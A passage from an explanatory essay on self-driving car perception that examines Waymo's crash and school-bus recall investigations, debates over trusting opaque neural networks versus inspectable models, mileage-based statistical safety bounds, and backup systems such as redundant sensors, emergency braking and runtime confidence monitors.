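Waymo doesn't define the damage score in the filing. It is presumably an estimate of how much harm a collision with the object would do, so that a car brakes for a concrete block but not for a plastic bag. The form's field for the cause of the defect contains only "NR", for "not reported". The four conditions explain how the car came to hit the pole, but not why the perception system gave a solid wooden pole a low score.

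Waymo began working on a fix the day after the crash, and 16 days after the crash every affected car had the new software and map. This is good evidence that engineers can correct a fault without reading a network's features, at least if the system has named intermediate outputs such as a damage score, since a low score is easy to spot in a log. Adding the missing road edges to the map also keeps cars away from mapped poles, whatever score the network gives them.

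It is harder to tell whether the fix works for other objects. The Robot Report quotes Waymo calling the crash "a mapping and software issue", which doesn't reveal whether the company retrained a network or added a rule. A rule that raises the score of anything labelled "pole" works only if the label is correct, while retraining might also change the scores of other objects. Without knowing why the pole scored low, an engineer couldn't predict whether bollards or stop sign posts would too, but could measure their scores by running the network on recordings of many such objects.

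In *The Waymo Utility Pole Crash* (2024), Koopman asked how a low score for utility poles could have passed reviews, simulation and road tests. The four conditions suggest that ordinary driving would rarely expose the error, because a wrong score does no harm if the map has a road edge or if the car's path doesn't lead to the pole. In the cyclist test with CW-Net, a backup system similarly hid a planning fault by stopping the car. Engineers would have been more likely to find the pole error by checking the scores directly than by counting collisions.

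### School buses, 2025 and 2026

In the United States, a school bus flashes red lights and swings out a small stop sign while children get on or off. Waymo's cars repeatedly drove past buses showing these signals in Austin, Texas, and in Atlanta. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October 2025 (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025).

The Austin school district, Austin ISD, found its cases by reviewing bus camera video after learning of an incident in Atlanta. Its bus drivers had not reported any of them, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. Austin ISD's letter to Waymo, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), reports 19 violations since the start of the school year. Five came after Waymo wrote to the district on 5 November to reassure it. Waymo didn't finish installing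 a software fix until 17 November, so some or all of those five may have involved cars that didn't yet have it.

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which covers 3,067 vehicles, Waymo explained why its cars had stopped, or begun to stop, for a school bus and then driven on while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. Waymo had designed the software to avoid blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted what other road users would do, after which it sometimes calculated that the car was blocking the bus and should move out of the way.

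By this account, the fault lay in the predictions and the priority the software gave them. Recognition was not the main problem, because the car had already responded to the bus. With the fix, the car no longer prioritizes clearing the way over staying still for a school bus with active signals. But Waymo didn't explain why the new method predicted that the car was blocking the bus, and the filing's cause field is blank. If a neural network makes those predictions, they may be as hard to explain as a detector's labels.

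The explanation may not cover every case either. In the NHTSA filing, Waymo linked 12 citations to this behaviour, fewer than the 19 violations the district had already counted. The Atlanta incident appears to have been different. Waymo said the car had approached from an angle at which the lights and stop sign were not visible, according to Reuters as quoted by The Autopian. That suggests that the sensors' view was limited, or that the car was not cautious enough around a school bus whose signals were hidden.

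Violations continued after the fix. By mid-January 2026, the Austin count had reached 24, with new cases on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* (2026). Waymo told the station that it had collected data with the district on "various light patterns and conditions". Collecting this data is consistent with the cars having trouble recognising the signals, but it doesn't show that they did.

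The January case is the best documented. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an empty Waymo car that stopped for a bus with flashing red lights and two extended stop arms, in clear daylight. The car then sent a remote worker in Michigan the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five human-driven vehicles also passed it.

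The wrong answer explains why the car drove on, but not why its software requested human confirmation. The perception system may have had low confidence in its detection of the lights or the stop arms, or a rule may have required confirmation even when confidence was high. A record of the detector's labels and scores just before the prompt would help distinguish these explanations. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reported in January that the inquiry could take 12 to 14 months.

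On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a further investigation, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the 2025 fix had worked. Most of the incidents occurred after Waymo said it had completed the fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports Waymo's reply that it had received no citations since March 2026. NHTSA still has to determine the causes, so it is not yet known whether perception was at fault in the later violations. The fix may have addressed only one of several causes, which would explain why the violations continued.

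These cases also show why investigators need evidence from outside the car. If a detector misses a stop arm completely, the log has no entry for it. A company can find some cases itself, as Waymo did when its monitoring identified an incident on 22 September 2025 that led to no citation. But most of the public evidence comes from bus-mounted cameras, which Austin ISD had installed on all 519 of its buses in 2024, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*. Koopman argues in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that the known cases are probably only a small part of the total, because other places have no such cameras.

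### Emergency scenes and construction zones

Similar uncertainty surrounds a wider pattern that NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, described in a letter to driverless car developers on 8 July 2026. NHTSA (2026) had documented cars that drove into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or "failed to recognize and respond to" flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. Morrison called this a "functional insufficiency" and rejected the idea that emergency scenes are rare edge cases. The letter names no company, but according to The Next Web's *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference*, the details point to Waymo.

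The letter gives no technical cause, and the phrase "recognize and respond" covers two different faults. The detector might miss a burning flare because few training images contained one. Alternatively, the detector might identify the flare correctly, but the planner might treat it as debris and steer around it into the closed lane. Both faults would look the same from the roadside, but the first calls for better training data or a different sensor, and the second for a different driving rule.

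Waymo's recalls from the same year include examples of both. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the company reported an error in response rather than detection, in which its cars on faster roads might detect a lane that could be too flooded to cross and slow down without stopping.

The construction-zone recall, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), is less clear about the cause. In six events in Phoenix in April, Waymo's cars did not recognise ramp-closure signs and drove past them into freeway construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones marking a closed lane. Waymo attributed the defect to giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone". The "and/or" leaves open how many of the 13 events were perception errors.

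Waymo restricted freeway driving until it could identify and address the root causes, and began lifting the restrictions on 25 June. The company may therefore know more about the causes than it published in this filing, where the cause field is again blank. The fix improved recognition, changed the priorities and made cars slow down when they detect that they may be in a construction zone. The last change is useful even when recognition is uncertain, because the car can slow down without first having to confirm that it is in a construction zone.

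### Unreadable features or design choices

Ordinary design choices contributed to all four failures for which the public evidence is reasonably detailed. In the Tempe crash, Uber's software deleted an object's history. In the Cruise crash, Cruise's software pulled the car over after a collision. In the utility-pole collision, Waymo's map lacked a road edge. In the first series of school-bus violations, a rule about blocking other vehicles outweighed the duty to wait for a school bus. Engineers could understand and change each of these without examining a network's features.

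Unexplained perception outputs also played a part in three of the four failures: the changing labels in Tempe, the wrong collision type in San Francisco and the low damage score in Phoenix. Learned features are a plausible cause in Tempe and Phoenix, but the lidar's limited view may be enough to explain the San Francisco error. No public evidence shows that unreadable features alone caused any of the four failures. The causes of the later school-bus violations and the emergency-scene incidents are unpublished, so these cases can't count as evidence for either explanation.

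This count probably understates the role of learned features, because design faults are much easier to find. An investigator can read a rule that delays braking for one second and calculate its effect. A learned feature that causes the network to classify a woman with a bicycle as a vehicle appears in no design document, so investigators would have to search for it with experiments like those in the earlier sections. They can run those experiments only if the company keeps the raw sensor data and the exact version of the network that was running. With only a list of labels and times, they can reconstruct what the car did but can't test why the network produced those labels.

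## Whether a good driving record can justify trust

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, and they crash much less often than human drivers in the same cities. If that record is good enough, passengers and regulators might not need to know how the cars' networks recognise a stop sign. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether reliability can replace understanding. The answer depends partly on how much can be concluded from a given number of miles.

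### The argument from reliability

In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) argue that people can be justified in trusting computer simulations they don't fully understand. They call a process opaque to a person who can't access and check every step that justifies its result, and essentially opaque if no human could do so, given our limited lifespans and mental capacity.

Vision networks easily meet this definition. The VGG layer with 73,728 weights applies them at 112 by 112 positions in each image, which takes about 925 million multiplications. An engineer checking one multiplication per second nonstop would need about 29 years to check that layer's work on a single image.

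Durán and Formanek's argument runs as follows:

1. Nobody can check every step of a complex computation.
2. A belief can still be justified if it comes from a process that reliably produces true beliefs.
3. People can establish that a computation is reliable by methods outside the computation itself.
4. Therefore, people can be justified in believing results whose computation they can't check.

They call this view computational reliabilism. As evidence for the third premise, they name verification and validation, robustness tests, a history of successes and failures, and expert knowledge. For a stop-sign detector, validation would mean comparing its outputs with real signs, and a robustness test might change the light or the background.

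Durán and Formanek also answer Julian Newman, who argues that well-designed software isn't opaque because its modular structure lets engineers find and correct errors. They reply that good software design hides details on purpose. In a self-driving car, Newman's point applies at the boundary between perception and planning, where engineers can read the object list, but not inside the detector, which has no readable modules for "red" and "octagon".

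"Grounds for Trust" (Durán and Formanek, 2018) argues that trust in computer simulations can rest on four sources: verification and validation, robustness analysis, a history of successful and unsuccessful implementations, and expert knowledge. Much of the argument is meant to extend to other uses of computers, as long as suitable methods for establishing reliability exist. Expert knowledge is the hardest of the four to extend to a perception network. The programmers of a weather simulation know the physical equations it should solve, so they have reason to expect sensible results in conditions they haven't tested. A stop-sign detector learns its features from training data, so trust in it has to rest more heavily on tests and past performance.

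Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, made a similar argument about medicine in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they are still uncertain why lithium stabilises mood. They were right to prescribe both, because experience and trials showed that the drugs worked. But doctors have also used harmful treatments because they relied on plausible theories about mechanisms. London concludes that regulators should ask for evidence of accuracy and reliability instead of an explanation, and restrict each system to tasks where such evidence exists.

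One weakness of the comparison with drugs is that car companies repeatedly change their software, while an aspirin tablet contains the same molecule that researchers tested. London's restriction to tested tasks is also hard to apply on public roads, where a car can't avoid unfamiliar combinations of sign, light and background.

### The argument for models that people can inspect

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, took the opposite side in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). Her argument has three main premises:

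1. If a decision can seriously harm people, those responsible for it must be able to find and correct its errors.
2. A separate explanation of an opaque model can't be completely faithful. If it were, it would compute the same thing as the model, and nobody would need the model.
3. For many problems, a model that people can inspect is about as accurate as an opaque one.

She concludes that people should use inspectable models for such decisions, instead of trying to explain opaque ones afterwards.

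The unfaithful heatmaps described earlier support the second premise, although an incomplete explanation can still expose a gross error. The third premise is the most doubtful for cars. Rudin's best examples make predictions from tables of data, such as whether someone will reoffend given their age and criminal record. In such cases many models fit the data about equally well, so at least one is likely to be simple.

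For images, she pointed to networks that compare parts of a picture with parts of training pictures. Such a network could show that a red octagon resembles a stop sign it was trained on, but not whether the resemblance lay in the colour or the outline. The readable programs that once recognised signs were also much less accurate than the networks that replaced them. Cammarata's redesigned classifier, whose units are nearly all easy to interpret, would strengthen the third premise if detectors can use the same design.

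If no inspectable detector is accurate enough, Rudin's rule would mean either accepting more recognition errors or keeping the cars off the road. Defenders of her view can reply that accuracy in tests can differ from accuracy in use, and that engineers improve a model faster when they can see its mistakes. Both sides accept measured performance as evidence, but they disagree about how far good performance in past conditions predicts performance in new ones.

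### Human drivers are opaque too

Society licenses people to drive after an examiner watches them for less than an hour, without inspecting their brains, so it seems inconsistent to demand an explanation of every feature in a network.

A driving examiner relies on much prior knowledge about people in general. A learner who stops at three stop signs in front of trees will almost certainly stop at one in front of a brick wall, because people recognise stop signs whatever is behind them. Experiments with altered backgrounds show that the same inference is unsafe for neural networks, so a self-driving car needs a much longer test than a person does.

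Shared software also makes errors less independent. When one human driver misreads a faded sign, the next will probably read it correctly. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* puts Waymo's fleet at more than 4,000 cars. If they all run the same network, they may all misread the sign in the same light. However, every car also adds to the evidence about the same software, and a single correction can reach all of them. According to Clubic, Waymo equates the total distance driven with more than 300 lifetimes of driving.

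People can say why they ran a stop sign, but their explanations may describe the real cause no more accurately than a driving model's would. This comparison is a good argument against requiring complete understanding of a model before trusting it, but it gives no reason to accept a short or narrow driving record as sufficient evidence.

### How many miles prove that a car is safe enough?

Suppose a car has fatal crashes at a constant rate of r per mile, and each crash is independent of the others. The chance of driving n miles without one is:

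P(no fatal crash) = e^(-rn)

To find the 95% upper bound on the rate, set this probability to 0.05. Then rn is the natural logarithm of 20, which is almost exactly 3, so:

upper bound on r ≈ 3/n

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND Corporation study, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock calculated that a company's cars would need to drive about 275 million miles without a fatal crash to show that they were at least as safe as human drivers, based on the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If the cars' true rate were higher than that, they would have less than a 5% chance of driving that far without a fatal crash.

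The US rate has since changed. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*, published in November 2026, estimates it at 1.02 for the first half of the year, which raises the requirement to 294 million miles. The rate is usually lower in the first half of a year. For all of 2025, NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities And Fatality Rate* (2026) gives 1.10, which would require 273 million miles.

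Waymo's total of 271.3 million is close to these figures, but its cars have been in at least one fatal crash. Tucson.com's *Data* describes a September 2025 crash in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and died after another car hit him. The human rates include crashes in which the driver was not at fault, so a fair comparison must count this one. Counting one fatal crash instead of none raises the upper bound from 3/n to about 4.74/n.

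The choice of human benchmark matters just as much. NHTSA's rate counts deaths, while Waymo counts the vehicles involved in a crash, so a two-car collision that kills one person counts once by NHTSA's method and twice by Waymo's. A study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), discussed below, recorded 4,895 vehicles involved in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles of human driving on the ordinary roads of Waymo's cities, or 2.2 per 100 million miles.

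| Human benchmark | Rate per 100 million miles | Miles needed with no fatal crash | Miles needed with one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths, rate used in 2016 | 1.09 | 275 million | 435 million |
| Deaths, 2025 | 1.10 | 273 million | 431 million |
| Deaths, first half of 2026 | 1.02 | 294 million | 465 million |
| Vehicles in fatal crashes, Waymo's cities, 2021 to 2024 | 2.2 | 136 million | 215 million |

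Waymo has driven far enough to pass the test in the last row if the crash that killed the motorcyclist was its only fatal one. A second fatal crash would raise the requirement to 286 million miles, slightly more than Waymo has driven. The last row uses the most suitable unit and the roads most similar to Waymo's, but it covers years when the national death rate was higher than it is now.

Measuring the death rate accurately takes much longer than bounding it. The margin of error is roughly 1.96 divided by the square root of the number of crashes, so a margin of 20% requires about 96 fatal crashes, or 9.4 billion miles at a rate of 1.02 per 100 million miles. According to Clubic, Waymo has not driven enough to analyse fatal crashes separately. The best evidence therefore concerns less severe, more common crashes.

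### Crash rates compared with human drivers

The most detailed recent comparison from outside Waymo is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), by staff at the IIHS, a research organisation funded by car insurers. It compares about 50 million driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin from 2021 to 2024 with 222 billion human miles in the same urban areas. It excludes freeways, where Waymo's driverless cars did not yet operate.

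Waymo's cars had 64 crashes serious enough for a reasonable person to report to the police, or 1.28 per million miles. That was 68% lower than the human rate of 4.06, with a 95% confidence interval of 60 to 75%. Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 81% lower than the human rate.

The latest peer-reviewed paper by Waymo's own researchers, Kusano and colleagues (2025), covers 56.7 million miles. Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026) reports 79% fewer injury crashes as its main result. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* also reports 85% fewer suspected serious injuries and 92% fewer crashes with pedestrians. The researchers' earlier paper, on 7.1 million miles, found 80% fewer injury crashes and 55% fewer police-reported crashes, according to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026).

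Waymo has since applied the same method to its full 271.3 million miles. It estimated that human drivers would have had about 58 crashes with a serious injury or death over that distance, while its cars had three.

| Data | Severity | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teoh and colleagues, 50 million miles | Police-reportable | 1.28 | 4.06 | -68% |
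| Teoh and colleagues, 50 million miles | Any injury | 0.28 | 1.49 | -81% |
| Waymo, 271.3 million miles | Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | -82% |
| Waymo, 271.3 million miles | Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | -82% |
| Waymo, 271.3 million miles | Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | -95% |

The two results for injury crashes are almost identical, but they are calculated from very different numbers. Waymo counts any alleged injury, which raises its own rate. It also raises the human rate to account for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. With these adjustments, the human rate in San Francisco is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles. Teoh and colleagues make neither adjustment and cover a wider area that includes Oakland, and their human rate is 1.27.

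In a deliberately harsh comparison, using Waymo's higher rate for its own cars, 0.67, and the lower human rate, 1.49, Waymo's cars would still have 55% fewer injury crashes. This comparison mixes different years and places, and it is unfair to Waymo because it ignores the injuries that people don't report. It suggests that Waymo's adjustments change the size of the gap but not which group has fewer crashes.

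### Objections to the comparison

Some of the uncertainty comes from deciding what counts as a crash. Hughes (2026) notes in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint* that crash data for self-driving cars are much harder to sort through than data for human drivers. Companies had to report even slight contact, while human drivers often report nothing.

Teoh and colleagues read the descriptions of 372 driverless Waymo crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police about each one. They classified 25 as "yes" and 39 as "maybe", and counted both groups. Waymo's crash rate would be 88% below the human rate if they had counted only the 25, and 83% above it if they had counted all 372. But counting all 372 would compare crashes as minor as a scratched bumper with crashes that people considered worth reporting.

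The team checked its judgements about which crashes were reportable against mentions of the police in the companies' reports. By its percentages, the police had some involvement in about 180 of the 736 crashes it studied across all companies, and it had counted 159 as reportable. Raising Waymo's count by the same proportion would still leave its rate 64% below the human rate.

Empty cars make the injury figures look better. Nobody was in the Waymo car in 31 of the 64 crashes, so there were fewer people to hurt. This doesn't affect the overall crash rate, and putting fewer people at risk is a real benefit unless empty robotaxis add to traffic.

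A more fundamental objection is that the human average includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Teoh and colleagues accept that beating this average doesn't make a car "safe". A comparison with sober, attentive drivers would be more demanding, but nobody records how many miles they drive. Insurance claims do allow a comparison with drivers of better-equipped cars. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles, which found 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than for human drivers overall and 90% fewer than for drivers of the newest cars, so modern safety equipment explains little of the difference.

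Waymo's driving record covers only a narrow range of conditions. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' concern that the cars use only urban roads that the company has mapped in advance, and IIHS president David Harkey described the cars as safer "on a limited scale" in IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). A weaker objection from critics is that Waymo's mileage is tiny compared with the more than 3 trillion miles that Americans drive each year. The precision of the comparison depends mainly on the smaller group, so with 64 Waymo crashes, the uncertainty would be nearly the same if the human sample were a hundred times larger.

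### What averages hide

An overall crash rate mixes common situations with rare ones. Suppose a car meets a particular situation once in 10 million miles, such as a temporary stop sign in front of wet leaves with the sun low behind it. In 200 million miles, it meets this situation about 20 times. If the car fails with probability p each time, the chance of 20 successes is:

(1 - p)²⁰

This equals 0.05 when p is about 0.14. A perfect record in these 20 encounters is therefore compatible with a failure rate of up to 14%. To bring the bound down to 1%, the car would need about 300 encounters without a failure, which would take 3 billion miles.

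Such a fault would hardly affect the average injury crash rate. If the car failed in 14% of the encounters and every failure injured someone, it would add 0.014 injury crashes per million miles to Waymo's rate of 0.67. Waymo could have an excellent overall record even if its cars were far worse than human drivers in this situation.

In a milder example from the IIHS study, Waymo's rate of crashes with cyclists was 19% higher than the human rate, but this was based on three crashes, and the confidence interval ran from 62% lower to 269% higher. Waymo's larger dataset had nine cyclist crashes with injuries, compared with an expected 65. More miles resolved the uncertainty about cyclists because cars meet them every day, but more miles won't resolve it for situations that are rare enough or that nobody has thought to count separately.

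Crash rates also leave out errors that happen to do no harm, such as missing a stop sign at an empty junction or passing a stopped school bus without hitting a child. Counting traffic violations would reveal more of these errors, provided that something other than the car's own perception system detects them.

A crash rate measures the whole service, including the map, lidar, planner, backup systems and remote workers. A low rate justifies trust in that combination more than in any single part. For example, a correct map could hide a camera network's failure to detect stop signs until the car reached a temporary sign that wasn't on the map.

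### Software updates and new cities

The mileage formula assumes that the rate r stays the same, but an update can change it. Applied strictly, the formula therefore counts only the miles driven since the latest update. That is too strict if the company has changed only the colour of a menu, but about right if it has retrained the perception network, because a retrained detector may keep its average score and still start missing signs that the old one recognised.

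A serious deterioration in safety would show up fairly quickly in ordinary injury crashes. Waymo drove about 50 million miles between the end of March and the end of June 2026. If a single software release had driven all of them and crashed at Waymo's usual rate, it would have had about 34 injury crashes, enough to estimate its rate at between 0.47 and 0.95 per million miles. The human benchmark is 3.77, so there would be little doubt that the release was safer than human drivers on average.

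The same 50 million miles are much weaker evidence about deaths. With no fatal crash, the upper bound on the death rate would be 6 per 100 million miles, about six times the national rate. The release would encounter the rare stop-sign situation only five times, and five successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 45%. If another release followed after three months, evidence would not accumulate across releases unless engineers had reason to believe that the relevant behaviour had stayed the same.

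Crash rates in a new city are also uncertain at first, as the IIHS figures for Austin show. Waymo's crash rate there was 3% higher than the human rate, based on two crashes in 555,000 miles. The true rate could have been anywhere from 87% lower than the human rate to almost four times as high. By June 2026, Waymo had driven 21 million miles in Austin, and according to Waymo, its rate of injury crashes was 84% below the human benchmark. The early result was probably due to chance, but nobody could have known that from the early Austin data alone.

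Insurers often deal with this problem by credibility weighting, which combines a small local record with a larger one from elsewhere:

estimate = Z × local rate + (1 - Z) × rate elsewhere

Z = local miles ÷ (local miles + K)

The constant K is larger when cities are expected to have similar rates. If K is 5 million miles, Austin's early record gets a weight of 0.10. Austin's rate is 3.60 crashes per million miles and the rate in the other three cities is 1.26, so the estimate for Austin is 1.49. The formula is useful for setting a premium, but it can't establish that the cities are similar. Choosing K requires knowing what the car's performance depends on.

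Waymo's driving record may not apply in snow. Waymo says the cities in its comparison have no appreciable snowfall, so its results provide almost no evidence about whether a car would recognise a stop sign half covered in snow, no matter how many miles it drives in Phoenix. Waymo also doesn't use this record to decide whether a new release is safe enough. It decides that beforehand, using separate tests and a safety case, which is a structured argument that the system is safe enough for its intended use.

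### Simulation and staged tests

A simulator can produce rare situations on demand and repeat them for every software release. *TeraSim* (2025) generated about 6,000 traffic episodes to test Autoware Universe, an open-source driving system. The system crashed about once every 240 miles, roughly 2,000 times as often as an average human driver. A crash rate that high can be measured in very few miles, and engineers can use the recorded crashes to see which situations the system needs to handle better.

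The simulator gave the planner the true positions of all objects and states of the traffic lights, so the test did not assess perception. A planner could pass every simulated episode and still drive through a real junction because the detector missed a sign. Testing the detector requires realistic sensor data, and a network may respond differently to simulated objects, such as leaves, than to real ones. Replaying recorded camera and lidar data avoids that problem, but only for scenes that a car has already encountered.

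Engineers can also stage the situation on a closed course. They could put a temporary sign in front of wet leaves and drive towards it 300 times, which would take days and avoid the 3 billion miles of ordinary driving needed for 300 encounters. If the car stops every time, the calculation again gives an upper bound of 1% on the failure rate, but only for the staged conditions. Three hundred approaches to the same sign and tree are much less informative than 300 encounters in different places, because whatever makes the network succeed once will probably make it succeed every time.

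### Where inspection adds to the record

For common situations and stable software, the reliability side has the better argument. Waymo's record is strong evidence that its service causes fewer injuries than average human driving in the places where it operates, and no heatmap or dictionary of features could provide comparable evidence. Rudin's objection is stronger where there is little driving data, as with rare situations, new places and software that has not yet been used on the road.

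Inspecting the model can help engineers decide how far a car's past successes apply to new situations. Suppose a car has stopped at all 20 temporary signs it has met. It may have recognised the signs, or it may have stopped because the car ahead did. Both explanations fit the record, but they predict different behaviour on an empty road. Engineers could find out which is correct by removing the car ahead from the recorded images and running the model again, without waiting for another 10 million miles of driving.

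Engineers could use the same approach before releasing an update. If a feature for foliage lowers the new network's stop-sign score, they know to test signs in front of trees, even if the old network had no such weakness. Finding no weakness is much weaker evidence than finding one, so they would still need to test the release in as many different conditions as they can, and to limit the harm if the perception system fails in one they missed.

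## Backup systems, monitors and rules for perception that cannot be inspected

Engineers who can't rule out a hidden weakness in a stop-sign detector can still limit the harm it does. They can add a second sensor, a simple check for solid objects, emergency braking or a monitor that flags doubtful detections. None of these backups requires understanding the detector's features, but they help less if they fail on the same objects as the detector.

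### Different sensors

A camera records light from the scene, so its images lose detail at night and when the sun is low. Lidar supplies its own light and works in complete darkness, but fog and spray scatter its pulses. Radar works through fog but shows only an object's rough outline.

Each sensor, together with the software that turns its data into detections, forms a channel. Suppose a camera channel and a lidar channel each miss 1 object in 1,000, and the car reacts if either of them detects something. The car then misses an object only if both channels do:

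P(both miss) = P(camera misses) × P(lidar misses, given that the camera has missed)

If the camera and lidar each miss 1 object in 1,000 and their misses are independent, both miss 1 object in a million. If lidar instead misses 10% of the objects that the camera misses, both miss 1 in 10,000, a hundred times as many.

| Share of the camera's misses that lidar also misses | Objects that both miss |
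|---|---|
| 0.1% (independent) | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 50% | 1 in 2,000 |

A third independent channel with the same miss rate would reduce the combined miss rate from 1 in a million to 1 in a billion. But if the third channel also misses the objects that both camera and lidar miss, the combined rate stays at 1 in 10,000.

Bad weather can produce shared misses even when the channels have no parts in common. Suppose 1% of objects appear in fog, where each channel misses 5% of them, and each channel misses 0.05% of the rest. Each still misses about 1 object in 1,000 overall. Even if the two channels fail independently within each type of weather, the share that both miss is:

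(0.01 × 0.05 × 0.05) + (0.99 × 0.0005 × 0.0005) ≈ 0.000025

That is 1 in 40,000, and nearly all of these misses happen in fog. Multiplying the overall rates would give an estimate of 1 in a million.

Unusual objects can also defeat both the camera and lidar channels. A person lying on the road gives lidar only a few low points and gives the camera an unfamiliar outline. The two channels' networks may also learn from the same labelled scenes, and if overturned scooters were never labelled in those scenes, both networks learn to treat them as background. A single network that combines camera and lidar data is only one channel, because one bad feature can spoil its output even when both sensors work.

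Engineers can measure the overlap by collecting objects that the camera channel missed and counting how many lidar also missed. If lidar detects all of 300 such objects, the formula used earlier for crash-free miles puts the overlap below about 1%. Collecting 300 misses takes about 300,000 labelled objects, and confirming that both channels miss only 1 object in a million would take about 3 million. The count also leaves out any object that the human labellers missed.

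If the car reacts to either channel, it gets the false alarms of both, or about two an hour if each channel raises one. Requiring both channels to agree would remove most false alarms, but the car would then miss nearly 2 objects in 1,000, more than with one channel alone.

A second sensor helps less with stop signs than with pedestrians, because lidar doesn't capture a sign's colour and lettering. The map is often the most useful second source of information, unless the sign is temporary.

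### A check for solid objects

A simple obstacle check uses lidar points and the car's planned path, and needs no label. A typical version works like this:

1. Estimate the road surface and discard the points that lie on it.
2. Mark the strip of road that the car will cover.
3. Group the remaining points inside the strip, and ignore groups with very few points.
4. Output the distance to the nearest group, and brake if it is shorter than the stopping distance plus a margin.

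The stopping distance is:

speed × delay + speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration)

A vehicle travelling at 30 miles per hour (13.4 metres per second), with a delay of half a second and a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared, needs 6.7 + 12.8 = 19.5 metres to stop. An engineer can follow every step of this calculation, and it works equally well for a fallen branch, a mattress and a trailer on its side.

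Such a check would not have relied on the low damage score that Waymo's perception system gave the utility pole in Phoenix. But a car must judge what it can safely drive through, because steam, blowing leaves and plastic bags also reflect laser light. Without a label or a score, the car would brake for all of them. Raising the minimum number of points prevents some of these stops but makes the check miss thin or distant objects.

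The check can also react too late to something about to enter the path. In Tempe, the woman was only partly in the car's way 1.5 seconds before impact. With the same delay and deceleration as above, the car needed about 36 metres to stop but was about 29 metres from her. A check of the current path would therefore probably have reduced the impact speed without preventing the collision. To prevent it, the car had to predict where she was going.

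The check also does not help with a missed stop sign, because the post stands beside the road, outside the strip, so the car drives on. Tesla's occupancy network also detects objects without naming them, but it uses a neural network to compute which space is occupied, so its mistakes are as hard to explain as a detector's.

### Emergency braking

Automatic emergency braking calculates the time to collision by dividing the distance to an object ahead by the speed at which the car is closing in on it. It applies the brakes when that time falls below a threshold.

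Suppose the threshold is 1.5 seconds. A car approaching a stationary vehicle at 15 metres per second starts braking 22.5 metres away and, at the same deceleration as before, needs about 16 metres to stop. At 40 metres per second, or about 90 miles per hour, it starts braking 60 metres away but needs 114. To avoid that collision, the system has to brake much earlier, which causes more false alarms because the object is still small in the image and the road may still clear on its own.

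Preliminary tests of 2025 models found that current automatic emergency braking systems have difficulty avoiding contact consistently at high speed and in low light, according to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*. A federal standard will require these systems to activate at up to 90 miles per hour and to avoid vehicles and pedestrians in a series of tests. On 24 November 2026, the agency proposed moving large carmakers' deadline for meeting the standard from September 2029 to September 2031, and asked for data on unnecessary braking. Camera-based detectors also work less well at night, so the backup is weak in some of the conditions where the car needs it most.

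Regulators outside the United States are working on the same problem. GlobalAutoRegs, a site that collects documents on vehicle rules, reports that a UN working group met in Tokyo in November 2026 and agreed to prioritize night tests with pedestrians. The group plans for the new requirements to take effect in September 2028, with a transition period into 2030 or 2031.

The braking rule is easy to read, but its inputs often come from a learned detector. If the rule uses the same object list as the planner, it can't trigger braking for a pedestrian who isn't on the list. The backup that stopped Motional's car for a cyclist worked because the perception system had detected the rider. Volvo's built-in braking, which Uber had switched off, would have been more independent of Uber's perception software.

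### Monitors for low confidence and unfamiliar images

A runtime monitor checks the perception network while the car drives. The simplest version flags any detection whose confidence score is below a threshold. The car can then slow down, wait for a better view or ask a remote worker.

A network's high confidence is weak evidence that an object resembles its training data. *Playing it safe with machine learning*, an overview by the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS, describes a network trained only on cats and dogs. Shown a picture of an elephant, the network still divides 100% confidence between "cat" and "dog". The calculation that turns raw scores into confidence scores also tends to overweight the leading class.

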